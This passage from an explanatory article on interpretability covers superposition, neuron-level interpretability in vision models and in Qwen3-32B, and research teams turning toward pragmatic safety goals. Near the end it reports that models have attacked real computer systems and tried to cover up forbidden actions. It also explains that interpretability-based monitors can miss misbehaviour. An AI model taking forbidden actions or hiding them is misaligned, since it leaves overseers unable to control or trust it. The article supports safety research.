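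He also retrained the classifier with standard architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to at least 99 per cent. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions stood for broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, which divided into specific cars in the larger versions. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have had the most neurons that mixed unrelated features. Their broader but coherent concepts are good evidence against superposition as the reason the original network's neurons were hard to interpret.

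The evidence on language models is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative half of a neuron's range) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many apparent extra meanings turn out to be extensions of the first. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then responded to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in sequence.

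These figures are far from the 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 neurons that GPT-4 could explain well in 2023, in a project that Cammarata started. But that test measured explained variance, while he acknowledges that his figures depend heavily on how far one looks into the weak activations, where superposition is most likely to show up. In the network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its primary feature, and the other features show up only in the weaker ones.

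Clean neurons would not remove superposition from the residual stream either. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, which is 112 neurons per dimension. If most of them had different jobs and their outputs varied independently, the stream would receive far more features than it has dimensions. Later layers might not need to read all of these features separately, and many neurons may do closely related jobs. Still, the more distinct features Cammarata finds in the neurons, the more features must share the stream's dimensions if the model keeps them all readable. Under his hypothesis, researchers could read the algorithm from the neurons without deciphering the stream.

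### From complete explanation to nearer goals

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well.

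Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main long-term project had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

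Several of the reasons to reverse engineer large models have little to do with superposition, and would be just as urgent if every feature had its own neuron. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only their outputs may miss more. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to work out why.

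Lindsey also writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and superposition probably does contribute to this difficulty. The team needed dictionaries because of superposition, and the dictionaries introduced reconstruction errors and interference weights. But the size of models would be a problem even without superposition. Even after the researchers had filtered out most of the interference, their description of the tiny one-layer language model was far longer than the list of its weights.

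Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. This is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses such translations in monitors that it runs in production. A monitor can be useful without a complete list of features, because it only has to catch some misbehaviour that other methods miss. But since it may miss other misbehaviour, a lack of alarms can't establish that a harmful mechanism is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.
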